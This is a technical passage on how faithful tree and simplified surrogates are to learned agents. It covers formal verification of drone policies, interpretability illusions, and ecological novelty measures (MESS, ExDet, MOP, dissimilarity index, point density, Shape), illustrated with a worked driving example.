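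In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) obtained much higher fidelity with large trees. Their agents are simulated drones that exchange messages while trying to capture three fixed targets on a 20 × 20 grid. For teams of five, the researchers fitted trees to 100,000 state–action pairs from 1,000 episodes, describing each state with 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within communication range. The trees had about 1,800 internal nodes each and chose the same action as the drones' networks in 97.9% of 20,000 held-out pairs. Trees of the same depth reached 78.2% when they used only the 14 numbers that each drone observes directly.

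A tree with 1,800 nodes is too large to take in at a glance, so Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves. Trees limited to a depth of 10 instead of 15 had a fidelity of 91.2%.

| Surrogate | States used for fitting | States used to measure fidelity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Zhao, Ms. Pac-Man, logistic regression | 36 boundary states | Play over 100 episodes | 82.9% |
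| Qian and Zhao, RoadRunner, tree | 153 boundary states | Play over 100 episodes | 54.7% |
| Qian and colleagues, lunar landing, tree | Every state the agent visited | Play in the same game | 78.0% |
| Farooq and Iqbal, drones, trees | 100,000 pairs from 1,000 episodes | 20,000 held-out pairs | 97.9% |

All of these scores come from the same game or task as the fitting data, so none of them covers a changed game or an episode that starts in an unusual position.

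### Proofs about the tree and the behaviour of the network

Farooq and Iqbal extracted their trees because trees are much easier to analyse than neural networks. They translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems with random elements. PRISM calculated a 0.3% probability of a collision during a 200-step episode, below the researchers' limit of 1%. Sixteen of the 18 properties they checked held.

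The trees and the networks choose different actions in about 2.1% of states, so a result for the trees need not hold for the networks. Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound. If p is the probability of a bad outcome under the tree, ε the rate of disagreement and H the number of steps, then the probability under the network is at most

p + Hε.

The tree and the network follow the same path until they first disagree, and the chance that they disagree within H steps is at most Hε. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, this bound is 4.2. The researchers acknowledge that it is useless, since no probability can exceed 1.

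To guarantee a collision rate below 1%, given the trees' rate of 0.3%, ε would have to be less than 0.007/200, or one disagreement in about 28,600 states. A held-out set of 20,000 states is too small to establish this. Even if the tree matched the network in all of them, and the states were independent, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 0.015% at the 95% confidence level, which would make the bound on the collision rate 3.3%.

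The researchers therefore also ran the networks themselves for 10,000 simulated episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of them, close to the 0.3% for the trees. Other results differed more, such as the share of episodes in which all three targets were captured, which was 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the trees. About 68% of the disagreements between tree and network occurred with at least three other drones in communication range, and only 7% occurred within two cells of another drone. The low share at close range may explain why the collision figures are so similar, although drones may also spend little time that near each other.

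The simulation gives stronger evidence about the networks than the proof does, because it tests them directly. But both cover only episodes in which the drones start at random grid positions. Farooq and Iqbal caution that results could differ if the drones start clustered together or near the edge. They add that users can repeat the verification for other starting positions without fitting new trees. The new figures would hold for the trees but might not apply to the networks, because the fidelity score doesn't cover the states that follow from those starts.

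A tree can also fail on inputs that the network handles correctly. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played a simplified version of Pong perfectly in test games. They then checked the tree formally and found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree moves the paddle back and forth and can miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault, though the researchers could not tell whether it had others. They fixed the tree by adding a rule at the top, then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

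This proof is very valuable if the tree is going to control the paddle, because it then applies to the system in use. It doesn't show whether the network can lose. Similarly, a proof that the driving tree brakes at 45 metres per second with a 35-metre gap would be correct but would be no evidence about the agent.

### Fidelity on new kinds of input

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified models stay faithful on new kinds of input. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on 200,000 strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict closing brackets, which requires finding the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They then tested the models on familiar arrangements of brackets with the types changed, on new arrangements,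 and on deeper nesting.

A transformer finds the relevant earlier bracket through attention, which compares lists of numbers that represent the positions in the string. The researchers collected these lists for 1,000 training strings, kept only the few directions in which they varied most, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

A simplified model with only four directions made almost exactly the same predictions as the original model on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. At depths of 11 and 12, a version with eight directions got some cases wrong that the original got right.

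The simplification keeps whatever varied most in the sample, so it depends on which inputs the sample contains. Friedman and colleagues suggest that coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, was enough for familiar strings. The original model needed finer distinctions for harder strings, and the simplification removed them. A small decision tree can fail in a similar way, since it leaves out variables that made little difference in its reference data. Friedman and colleagues think that including unfamiliar inputs in the sample might help in some cases, but that a simplified model could still miss features that the original represents only weakly.

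A simplified model can also do better than the original. In another test, the simplified model's attention mechanism used only its top-ranked position, a change that doesn't depend on any sample. This model stayed faithful to the original on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, where the original got about 75% of predictions right. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have overestimated the original's accuracy on deeper nesting.

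*ORCAID* (2026) describes a way to use such differences to find an agent's weaknesses. The method fits readable rules to an agent, mirrors a rule so that it applies to the opposite situation, and makes the agent follow it there. If the agent then earns more reward, it had been handling the mirrored situation badly. The mirrored rule is useful in these cases because it does not describe what the agent does.

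Friedman and colleagues found a similar loss of fidelity in larger transformers trained to predict the next character in Java code. They simplified one attention component at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest effect came from simplifying a component that helps the model repeat names from earlier in the code, which left agreement on repeated names at 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Agreement did not clearly drop on Java code nested more deeply than the training code, possibly because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

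These models were small, and each simplified version kept most of the original network. A tree fitted separately to an agent's actions shares no parts with the agent, so the drops may differ in size for trees.

Chlenski and colleagues used each of 11 language models as a surrogate for the others, without fitting it to them. They compared the 55 pairs of models in seven settings. In 360 of the 385 comparisons, the models agreed more closely on their answers than on how much those answers shifted when the researchers removed part of the text. Removing single words instead of whole sentences lowered the median agreement on these shifts from 0.451 to 0.168, while agreement on the answers stayed at about 0.72.

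The count of 360 exaggerates the difference between answers and reasons, because some of the agreement on answers arises only because both models were often right. The medians for answers and for the effects of removing sentences were 0.498 and 0.428 among questions whose correct answer was "true", and 0.407 and 0.429 among those whose correct answer was "false". Removing text also produces unusual inputs, so some of the disagreement may reflect how the models handle incomplete passages.

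Chlenski and colleagues also examined when a surrogate gives the right explanation for a particular question. They used Qwen 2.5-14B, a model with public weights, to identify the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. It succeeded 82% of the time on the one-third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, compared with 29% for random guessing and 63% for a simple method based on shared words. It succeeded on 47% of the remaining questions. Selecting the questions on which the surrogate was most confident did not raise the success rate for any of the 12 pairs of models they tested.

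## Values outside the sampled range and new combinations of familiar values

A state can be new to a surrogate in two ways. Range novelty means that at least one variable lies outside its range in the reference data, such as a speed of 45 metres per second when no recorded car exceeded 30. Combination novelty means that each variable lies within its recorded range but the values have not occurred together. For example, the data may include many fast cars and many short gaps but no fast car close behind another.

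New combinations of familiar values are easy to overlook and can be common. In *Here be dragons*, Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014) modelled *Acacia cyclops*, an Australian shrub introduced to many other countries, and compared the climates in their reference data with climates around the world. At 10,785 points on the world map, every climate variable was within its range in the reference data, so a check of each variable's range would have accepted them all. But at 6,617 of these points (61%), the combination of values did not follow the correlations found in the reference data.

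The measures that ecologists use for this are simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose that the reference data for a driving agent's surrogate consist of five states, with invented numbers:

| Speed (m/s) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 10 | 18 | 30 | 38 | 54 |

The agent leaves a longer gap when it drives faster, so that it is always between 2.25 and 2.7 seconds behind the car ahead. Three new states then come up:

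- P is a car at 24 metres per second with a gap of 50 metres, which is faster than any recorded car.
- Q is a car at 18 metres per second with a gap of 12 metres. Both values are within their ranges, but Q is only two-thirds of a second behind the car ahead.
- R is a car at 12 metres per second with a gap of 28 metres, which is very similar to one of the recorded states.

### Range novelty and MESS

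Elith, Kearney and Phillips (2010), in *The art of modelling range-shifting species*, introduced the multivariate environmental similarity surface, or MESS, which ecologists use to map how similar each place is to their reference data. *Calculate Multivariate Environmental Similarity*, a program that implements their algorithm, scores each variable separately. Let p be the new value, min and max the smallest and largest reference values, and f the percentage of reference values below p. The score is

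- 100 × (p − min) / (max − min) if f = 0,
- 2f if f is above 0 and at most 50,
- 2 × (100 − f) if f is above 50 and below 100,
- 100 × (max − p) / (max − min) if f = 100.

The MESS value is the lowest of these scores, and the variable with the lowest score is the most dissimilar variable.

Within the range, the score depends on rank. It is 100 at the median of the reference values and falls towards 0 at either end. Outside the range, it is negative and depends on distance, so a score of −25 means the value lies a quarter of the range's width beyond the nearest limit.

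| State | Speed score | Gap score | MESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (24 m/s, 50 m) | −25 | 40 | −25 |
| Q (18 m/s, 12 m) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| R (12 m/s, 28 m) | 80 | 80 | 80 |

P's speed is 4 metres per second above the highest recorded speed, and the recorded speeds span 16, which gives a speed score of −25. For Q, four of the five recorded speeds are below 18, so the speed score is 2 × (100 − 80), or 40. One of the five recorded gaps is below 12 metres, so the gap score is 2 × 20, also 40. Q passes because its speed and gap are each fairly ordinary and the calculation doesn't consider them together.

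Elith and colleagues developed MESS while modelling the cane toad, an invasive species that is still spreading across Australia. They combined records of the toad with one of three sets of comparison points: places where surveyors had not found it, random points from the area it could have reached by then, or random points from the whole continent. All the predictions required some extrapolation, which was most extreme for models fitted to the surveyed absences, which cover a small part of Australia, and for predictions under a changed climate. Some models fitted to the surveyed absences predicted suitable habitat along the southern coast, while models fitted to random points predicted it only further north. The MESS maps showed that models fitted to the surveyed absences had to extrapolate even in today's climate.

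The researchers used the maps to decide which predictions to examine more closely. They also suggest that modellers could hide predictions in the flagged areas or treat the MESS value as a measure of uncertainty.

### Combination novelty and ExDet

Elith and colleagues acknowledge that MESS does not detect changes in the correlations between variables. They expect most models to be unreliable where important variables are correlated very differently than in the reference data. In Australia, for example, correlations between seasonal climate variables vary across the continent because the driest months fall in winter in the north and in summer in the south.

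Mesgaran and colleagues' tool, ExDet (short for extrapolation detection), has one score for range novelty and another for combination novelty. Bouchet, in *R/ExDet.R*, gives the calculation as computer code. The range score, NT1, is the sum over all variables of

min(x − min, max − x, 0) / (max − min),

where x is the new value of the variable. Each term is zero inside the range and negative outside it. P's speed contributes −4/16 and its gap contributes nothing, so its NT1 is −0.25.

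According to the manual for *r.exdet*, a tool for the GRASS mapping software, MESS uses only the most negative score, while NT1 adds up all the distances outside the range. A car at 24 metres per second with a 65-metre gap is outside both ranges by a quarter of their width. Its MESS value is −25, the same as P's, but its NT1 is −0.5. The sum also has a drawback, because five variables each slightly out of range can give the same total as one far out of range.

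If every variable is within its range, ExDet checks the combination using the Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far a point lies from the average of the reference data, accounting for each variable's spread and how the variables vary together. In the five reference states, faster cars have longer gaps, so a faster-than-average car with a short gap is much farther from the average by this measure than an equally fast car with a longer-than-average gap.

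Etherington (2021), in *Mahalanobis distances for ecological niche modelling and outlier detection*, gives the general formula for the squared distance:

D²(x) = (x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m),

where x is the list of new values, m the list of averages, and C the covariance matrix, a table of how much each variable varies and how each pair varies together. With two variables, this becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²),

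where z₁ and z₂ are the departures from the averages, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the variables.

The five states have an average speed of 12 metres per second (standard deviation 6.3) and an average gap of 30 metres (standard deviation 17.2), and the correlation between speed and gap is 0.9925. Q's speed is 0.95 standard deviations above average and its gap is 1.05 below. Q's D² is 267, but it would be only 2.0 if speed and gap were uncorrelated.

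The combination score, NT2, divides a state's D² by the largest D² among the reference states. The largest here is 2.91, for the car at 20 metres per second. Scores up to 1 mean the combination is similar to the reference data, and higher scores mean it is new.

| State | NT1 | D² | NT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.25 | – | – |
| Q | 0 | 266.7 | 91.7 |
| R | 0 | 0.91 | 0.31 |

ExDet therefore flags Q, which MESS does not, and gives the same results as MESS for P and R. Q's score is a ratio of squared distances, so Q lies about 9.6 times as far from the centre as the furthest reference state. The score is this high because the five states lie almost on a straight line, and the same car would score lower in real recordings, which have more scatter. The score doesn't measure how wrong the surrogate is at Q.

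The table has no NT2 for P because ExDet calculates it only for states within the sampled ranges. P's score would otherwise be 13, because a 50-metre gap is unusually short for this agent at 24 metres per second. ExDet can therefore miss a new combination when one of the state's values is out of range.

Because NT2 depends on the single most extreme reference state, one outlier can make it much more lenient. Etherington describes an alternative threshold. If the data are multivariate normal (the bell curve extended to several variables), D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per variable. With two variables, 95% of states would then have a D² below 5.99. This threshold depends less on individual records but assumes normality.

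The choice of variables also affects what ExDet flags. The documentation for dsmextra, a software package that includes ExDet, gives an example using sperm whale surveys off the east coast of the United States. The reference data are 949 stretches of sea surveyed by ship, and the predictions cover 5,285 map cells. With five variables, ExDet flags 65 cells for range novelty and 45 for combination novelty. With only three of them (depth, surface temperature and water productivity), it flags 213 cells for combination novelty. One likely reason is that the two omitted variables have some extreme values in the reference data, which raise the largest D² and so make the test more lenient.

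Adding variables can only increase the number of states with range novelty. If an agent's state has 50 variables and each is out of range 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 39% of states will have at least one variable out of range. Many of the resulting warnings may concern variables that hardly affect the agent.

### Predictions from trees for new combinations

Suppose that the agent speeds up in the two slowest reference states and keeps its speed in the other three. A tree can reproduce all five choices with a single split on speed:

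- If the speed is above 10 metres per second, keep the current speed.
- Otherwise, speed up.

This tree puts Q in the same leaf as the recorded cars at 12, 16 and 20 metres per second, so it predicts that the agent will keep its speed. Those cars all had a gap of at least 30 metres, while Q's gap is only 12 metres. The rule doesn't include the gap, so a reader can't tell from it that the fast cars in the data were all at a safe distance.

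A tree that splits on the gap at 24 metres would also have perfect fidelity on the reference data, because the five states are in the same order by speed and by gap. This tree puts Q with the slow cars and predicts that the agent will speed up, which disagrees with the first tree's prediction. Both may be wrong, since an agent that has always stayed more than two seconds behind the car ahead might well brake in Q. The reference data contain no braking, so no tree fitted to them could predict it.

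Zurell, Elith and Schröder (2012), in *Predicting to new environments*, showed a similar effect with an invented species, so they knew the correct prediction everywhere. The species preferred moderate temperatures and became more common as woodland cover increased. In one test, their samples covered the full range of both variables but left out some combinations. They fitted a generalized additive model, which adds together a smooth curve for each variable, and boosted regression trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees. In the missing combinations, the additive model continued the trend in the data, while the trees repeated the prediction for the nearest sampled conditions. The trees' predictions were inaccurate where woodland cover was high, especially at temperatures away from the optimum.

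The usual plots of the models' behaviour did not reveal this, because they show the effect of one variable with the others held at their averages. Zurell and colleagues suggest also drawing the curve with the other variables at their lowest, intermediate and highest values, and marking the parts that no sample supports. For the driving agent, this would mean plotting the tree's prediction against speed at several gaps. The plot for the tree that splits on speed would be identical at every gap, but the marking would show that the reference data contain no fast cars with a 12-metre gap.

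Trees do not always extrapolate worse than smooth models, and Zurell and colleagues warn against reading their results as general advice about methods. They also modelled the black grouse in Switzerland, where nobody knows the true answer. The two models made similar predictions for the current climate but very different ones for 2100, mainly in places with new conditions. They judged the additive model's response more plausible, reasoning that a species should become gradually rarer towards its physical limits. An agent's behaviour may change less gradually, since a very small change in the gap can make it switch from keeping its speed to braking.

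### Environmental overlap and mobility-oriented parity

Zurell and colleagues also proposed a simpler check for new combinations, called environmental overlap. They divide each variable's range into bins, five by default, which splits the space into cells. A new point counts as novel if its cell contains no reference data.

In the driving example, each speed bin is 3.2 metres per second wide and each gap bin is 8.8 metres wide. P is outside the grid. Q is in the highest speed bin and the lowest gap bin. That cell contains no recorded state, so the method flags Q. R passes because it shares a cell with the recorded car at 12 metres per second.

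This approach makes no assumption about the shape of the data, so it can follow curves and find holes. But the result depends on the number of bins. With one bin per variable, the check is the same as testing whether MESS is negative, and Q passes. With 20 bins, it flags R, because gaps of 28 and 30 metres fall on either side of a bin boundary. The check also gives only a yes or no, so a state just outside an occupied cell gets the same result as one far away.

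The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of variables. The grouse model had six variables, so dividing each into five bins gives 15,625 cells. The same division of the 50 features of Farooq and Iqbal's drones would give about 9 × 10³⁴ cells, but there are only 100,000 recorded states. Almost every new state could then look novel, even if it closely resembled a recorded one.

Owens, Campbell and colleagues (2013) introduced mobility-oriented parity (MOP), a modification of MESS, in *Constraints on interpretation of ecological niche models by limited environmental ranges*. MOP measures a new point's average distance to the nearest part of the reference data, such as the closest 20%, instead of using the point's rank on each variable. It labels any point outside the range of a variable as strict extrapolation.

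With five reference states, the closest 20% is one state. Measured in standard deviations, R is 0.12 from its nearest reference state and Q is 1.41 from its nearest. Under MOP, Q is therefore much less similar to the data than R, but the user has to decide what distance is acceptable. MOP labels P as strict extrapolation and would label a car at 100 metres per second the same way, so it doesn't show how far outside the range a state is.

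Ecologists disagree about whether MOP accounts for new combinations. *Assessing climate niche similarity between persian fallow deer (Dama mesopotamica) areas* uses MOP instead of MESS, which it criticises for judging points only by the range of each variable. But *From here and now to there and then* (Bouchet, Miller and colleagues, 2019) lists MOP, like MESS, as considering only range novelty. Both descriptions are partly right. MOP's distance increases for unusual combinations, as it does for Q, but the method has no built-in limit beyond which a combination counts as new.

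### The variable responsible for a warning

Besides a novelty score, MESS and ExDet identify the variable that contributes most to it. For P, both identify speed. A reader then knows that the agent has no recorded behaviour at such speeds, and the engineers know that they need recordings of faster driving. With only the score, they would have to compare every variable with its range, which is slow if there are 50 of them. *Intraspecific Niche Evolution in a Drought Deciduous Shrub* gives the identification of the variable as one reason for using ExDet to check whether models of one population would have to extrapolate to the climates of others.

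The variable's name also helps a reader compare the warning with the explanation. Suppose the tree's explanation for its prediction for P is that the speed is above 10 metres per second. The warning concerns the same variable, so the explanation relies on a rule that nobody has checked at this speed. The warning still matters if the explanation doesn't mention the flagged variable, since the tree may have left it out only because another variable varied with it in the reference data.

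For new combinations, ExDet reports the variable whose removal would reduce the Mahalanobis distance the most. Removing the gap lowers Q's D² from 267 to 0.90, and removing speed lowers it to 1.09. The gap is therefore the most influential variable, although removing either one eliminates more than 99% of D². Q's gap of 12 metres is unusual at its speed but not on its own, since the data include a gap of 10 metres. A reader who saw only "gap" might conclude that 12 metres is unusual at any speed.

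Engineers can sometimes make such a warning clearer by adding a variable that describes the relationship. Dividing the gap by the speed gives the time gap between the two cars, which is 2.25 to 2.7 seconds in the reference data but 0.67 seconds for Q. Adding the time gap as a third variable lowers Q's MESS value from 40 to −352 and makes the time gap the most dissimilar variable. The new combination now appears as a value outside the sampled range, in a form that a driver would understand at once. This works only if the engineers already know which relationship matters.

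In the sperm whale example, the water's productivity was the most influential variable in 39 of the 45 cells with new combinations. The documentation suggests that modellers may want to avoid variables that repeatedly lead to extrapolation, but this is risky for surrogates. If the engineers removed the gap from both the tree and the check, Q would pass because 18 metres per second is within the recorded range, even though the agent would still observe the gap and could react to it.

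### Curved and patchy data

MESS draws a box around the reference data, and ExDet adds an ellipse around their average, but real data may have neither shape. Bouchet and colleagues object that MESS uses straight limits although the data often form a slanted ellipse. They also note that ExDet's check for new combinations suits only numerical variables with linear correlations. An agent's state may include yes-or-no facts, such as whether the lane to the left is free, which an ellipse doesn't describe well. If two variables are perfectly correlated, the formula for D² divides by zero.

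If an agent drives repeatedly around a roundabout and its position is recorded as two variables, the recorded positions form a ring. Their average is the middle of the island, where the car has never been. At that point, D², NT2 and MESS all take their best possible values. D² and NT2 are zero, and MESS is 100 because the middle is the median of both variables. Environmental overlap with five bins would flag the point because no recorded position falls in the central cell, and MOP would give it a large distance.

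The same problem can occur with a single variable. If half the recorded speeds are between 10 and 15 metres per second and half are between 25 and 30, a speed of 20 has half the data below it and gets a score of 100, even though no recorded speed is within 5 metres per second of it. Recordings of agents can easily have such gaps, for example if engineers recorded city and motorway traffic but nothing in between.

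A few unusual records can also make the ellipse cover areas with no data. In the five-state example, a car at 18 metres per second with a 30-metre gap has an NT2 of 21. If the engineers add one near-collision, a car at 20 metres per second with a 10-metre gap, the first car's NT2 falls to 0.14, although its nearest reference state has not changed. The extra record weakens the correlation and widens the ellipse, which now includes the space between the near-collision and the other states.

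Some statistical methods fit the ellipse to the most concentrated part of the data and ignore the rest. Etherington tested two of them on an invented species and found no method that was best in all conditions. Etherington advises modellers to keep a smaller share of the data if their main worry is errors, and a larger share if it is biased sampling. Recordings from a simulator should contain few errors, but most of them usually show ordinary driving, so the engineers would probably do better to keep most of the data. Otherwise, the method might discard the near-collisions as outliers, and a reader who asked about a near-collision would get a warning even if the engineers had recorded several like it.

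## Distance from the data and how densely the data lie

MESS and ExDet do not flag the middle of the roundabout because they compare a new state with a summary of the reference data, such as a range or an average. Measures that compare a new state with individual reference states avoid this problem, because the middle is a radius away from every recorded position, while each recorded position has close neighbours.

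Chemists took this approach before ecologists did. They use models to predict a molecule's biological activity from its structure, and call the range of molecules for which a model works its domain of applicability. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space*, cite this work as a precedent for their method, which they designed for environmental maps.

### The dissimilarity index

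Meyer and Pebesma's dissimilarity index (DI) measures how far a new point is from the nearest reference point. The calculation has four steps:

1. Standardise each variable by subtracting its average in the reference data and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each standardised variable by its importance in the fitted model.
3. Find the distance from the new point to the nearest reference point.
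4. Divide this by the average distance between all pairs of reference points.

As a formula,

DI(x) = min d(x, tᵢ) / d̄, with d(a, b) = √( Σ wⱼ² (aⱼ − bⱼ)² ),

where the minimum is over all reference points tᵢ, d̄ is the average distance between pairs, wⱼ is the weight of variable j, and aⱼ and bⱼ are standardised values. A DI of 0 means that the new point is identical to a reference point. A DI above 1 means that it is further from its nearest reference point than two reference points are from each other on average. Doubling every weight doubles both distances, so only the ratios between the weights matter.

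In the driving example, giving speed and gap equal weights makes the average distance between the five reference states 1.79.

| State | Nearest reference state | Distance | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (24 m/s, 50 m) | 20 m/s, 54 m | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Q (18 m/s, 12 m) | 12 m/s, 30 m | 1.41 | 0.79 |
| R (12 m/s, 28 m) | 12 m/s, 30 m | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The index can also handle yes-or-no facts, which the software converts to zeros and ones and then standardises. Standardising gives rare facts a large influence on distance. If the lane to the left is blocked in half the recorded states, a change from free to blocked moves a state by 2 units. If it is blocked in only 1% of them, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the same change moves the state by 10 units. A new state with a blocked lane is then close only to the few recorded states that also had one. Support for such variables is still under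 development, according to a warning in the code that calculates the index for reference data (*R/trainDI.R*; Meyer, Ludwig and Schumacher, 2024).

A variable that never changed in the recordings has a standard deviation of zero, so the code stops with an error at the first step. If the engineers recorded only dry roads, they would have to remove the rain variable to get a result, and the index would then treat wet and dry roads the same. They would need a separate check that the rain variable still has its one recorded value.

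### The area of applicability

The area of applicability (AOA) is the set of points whose DI does not exceed a threshold. Meyer and Pebesma take the threshold from cross-validation so that the cross-validated error should hold on average within the area.

If a new point is no further from the reference data than the held-out points were from the data used to predict them, the cross-validated error should be a reasonable guide to the error there. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) explain in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* that this estimate does not count as valid for points further away, because cross-validation did not cover such dissimilar conditions.

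Meyer and Pebesma calculate a DI for each reference point using its distance to the nearest reference point in a different fold. They discard as outliers any values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile, then use the largest remaining value as the threshold.

If each of the five driving states is its own fold, four of them have a DI of 0.44. The fifth, the car at 20 metres per second, has a DI of 0.63 because its gap is 16 metres longer than the next car's. With four identical values, the interquartile range is zero, so the 0.63 counts as an outlier and the threshold is 0.44. Using the plain maximum instead would give a threshold of 0.63. With either threshold, P and R are inside the area and Q is outside.

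Meyer and Pebesma (2020) originally set the threshold at the 0.95 quantile of the reference points' DI values, in the preprint of *Predicting into unknown space*. They tried six quantiles on 972 simulated prediction tasks and chose the one at which the error inside the area best matched the cross-validated error. They cautioned that the simulations all had a similar design. For the driving states, this rule gives a threshold of 0.59 and the same three results.

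Discarding outliers prevents one unusual record from enlarging the whole area. Suppose the engineers add a near-collision to the data, with a car travelling at 20 metres per second and a 10-metre gap. This record has a DI of 0.91. If the threshold were the plain maximum, the area would then include any state with a DI up to 0.91, in every direction from the data. With outliers discarded, the threshold is 0.60.

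The code has since changed and now uses the outlier limit itself as the threshold, or the plain maximum if that is lower. The five original states still give 0.44, but adding the near-collision gives 0.76 instead of 0.60. Reports of an area of applicability should therefore name the software version.

P is inside the area although MESS flagged it for its speed. DI does not use ranges, and P is closer to the fastest recorded car than any two recorded cars are to each other. At a gap of 54 metres, a car would stay inside up to about 25 metres per second. Counting it as inside seems reasonable if the agent's behaviour changes gradually with speed, but the agent might start behaving differently at 22 metres per second, and the data could not show it.

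Q is outside, although MESS passed it. Each of its values is close to a recorded value, but no recorded state is close to Q on both. The cars at 16 and 20 metres per second have much longer gaps, and the car with a 10-metre gap is much slower.

The threshold and the error that goes with it both depend on how the states are divided into folds. With each state as its own fold, a tree that splits on the gap predicts all five held-out actions correctly. Suppose the engineers use two folds, one with the two slow cars and one with the three faster ones. The agent sped up in both states of the first fold and kept its speed in all three of the second, so a tree fitted to either fold is wrong about every state in the other. The threshold rises to 1.58, which puts Q inside the area, but cross-validated fidelity falls to zero. Q's position inside the area then implies only that the tree should do about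 as badly there as it did in cross-validation.

An area of applicability is therefore hard to interpret without the cross-validated score and the folds used to compute it. A larger area is not necessarily better, because engineers can enlarge it by testing the surrogate on harder folds and accepting a worse score.

Folds that are too easy cause the opposite problem. Suppose the engineers record each driving state twice, a tenth of a second apart, and the two records are nearly identical. If each record is its own fold, each has a neighbour at almost zero distance, so the threshold is also almost zero and even R is outside the area. Keeping both records of a state in the same fold solves this.

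*'caret' Applications for Spatial-Temporal Models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2026), the manual for the current software, describes an option that divides each DI by the threshold, so that the boundary is always at 1. With a threshold of 0.44, the scaled values are 0.86 for P, 1.80 for Q and 0.15 for R. This makes the index easier to read but hides changes in the threshold.

Meyer and Pebesma also suggest estimating how error changes with DI, as an alternative to a single boundary. They sort the held-out points by DI, calculate the error within a sliding window and fit a curve in which error never falls as DI rises. Engineers could use this curve to estimate fidelity at a DI of 0.2 or 0.4 and reject states where fidelity is too low for their purpose. To extend the curve, Meyer and Pebesma repeat the cross-validation using fewer, larger clusters of points as folds, which puts the held-out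 points further from the rest. The curve still has to end at the largest distances that cross-validation has tested.

### Local point density

The DI of a new state depends only on its nearest reference state, which may have many others around it or none. In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) therefore count the reference states within the threshold distance of the new state and call this number the local training data point density. If the density is zero, even the nearest reference state is too far away, so the new state is outside the area of applicability.

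With the plain maximum of 0.63 as the threshold, the density is 1 for P, 0 for Q and 3 for R. P has only the fastest recorded car nearby, while R has recorded cars on both sides. With the published threshold of 0.44, R's density falls to 1, the same as P's. Counts this small give little information, but real recordings would contain many more states.

Density can show when a prediction relies on very few records. Adding the near-collision to the data lowers Q's DI from 0.79 to 0.18, which puts Q well inside the area. But Q's density under the published rule is only 1, because the near-collision is the only similar record. If the agent sometimes chooses at random, or if something unrecorded affected its choice that time, the tree may have learned the wrong action for all such states.

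Schumacher and colleagues give an example of this kind for classification. A new point's nearest neighbour belongs to one class, but most of the points slightly further away belong to another. Most classifiers would assign the new point to its nearest neighbour's class, and the wider neighbourhood is the only sign that this may be wrong.

They also mapped both measures for a model of plant species richness in South America, fitted to data from 703 sites. In the western Amazon, both DI and density are low, so the predictions there depend on very few similar sites. A map of the area of applicability alone would not distinguish this region from well-sampled ones.

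A prediction can be good even where the data density is low. Schumacher and colleagues note that one reference point can be enough if the data contain little noise and small changes in the variables have little effect on the response. An agent on an empty road may well satisfy both conditions, but near the point where it switches from keeping its speed to braking, a small change in the gap can have a large effect on its response.

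The count can also make support look stronger than it is. A near-collision that lasts three seconds, recorded ten times a second, adds 30 very similar states. A new state like them could have a density of 30 even though all the evidence comes from one event. Counting the separate episodes the neighbours come from would be more informative.

The calculation is slow for large data sets because it compares every new point with every reference point. The 100,000 state–action pairs that Farooq and Iqbal used for their drones would also require about five billion distances among the reference states. Schumacher and colleagues suggest using a random subset of the reference data or stopping the count at a fixed maximum.

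### Shape

Ecologists have developed a similar measure called Shape, which differs from DI mainly in how it measures distance. Shape uses the Mahalanobis distance, as ExDet does, but measures it to the nearest reference point instead of the average:

Shape(x) = 100% × min dₘ(x, tᵢ) / A,

where dₘ is the Mahalanobis distance between two points and A is the average Mahalanobis distance of the reference points from their centre. At 100%, the nearest reference point is as far away as reference points typically are from the centre.

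| State | MESS | DI | Point density | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −25 | 0.38 | 1 | 431% |
| Q | 40 | 0.79 | 0 | 1,358% |
| R | 80 | 0.07 | 3 | 67% |

The densities in the table use the plain maximum as the threshold.

Shape has no default threshold. Its developers tested thresholds from 20% to 300%, and P and Q exceed all of them. R passes at 100% but fails at 50%, although it is within 2 metres of a recorded state.

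The developers see leaving the threshold open as an advantage because species differ, but they acknowledge that the choice is subjective. One way to choose is to score each reference state as if it were new. The five driving states then score from 77% to 155%, and a threshold of 100% would reject three of them. A threshold of 300%, however, would accept the middle of a roundabout, which scores 100% if the recorded positions are spread evenly around it.

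DI and Shape disagree about P because of the correlation between speed and gap. P is 4 metres per second faster than the fastest recorded car but has a gap 4 metres shorter, and DI treats both differences as small. The trend in the reference data would give a car at P's speed of 24 metres per second a gap of about 62 metres, and the Mahalanobis distance counts a departure from that trend very heavily. By this measure, the nearest state to P is the car at 16 metres per second with a 38-metre gap, rather than the one at 20 metres per second.

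The software for DI also offers the Mahalanobis distance, but according to its manual, only the ordinary distance has been tested. With the Mahalanobis distance, P's DI rises to 2.50 and the threshold rises to 0.90, so P is rejected.

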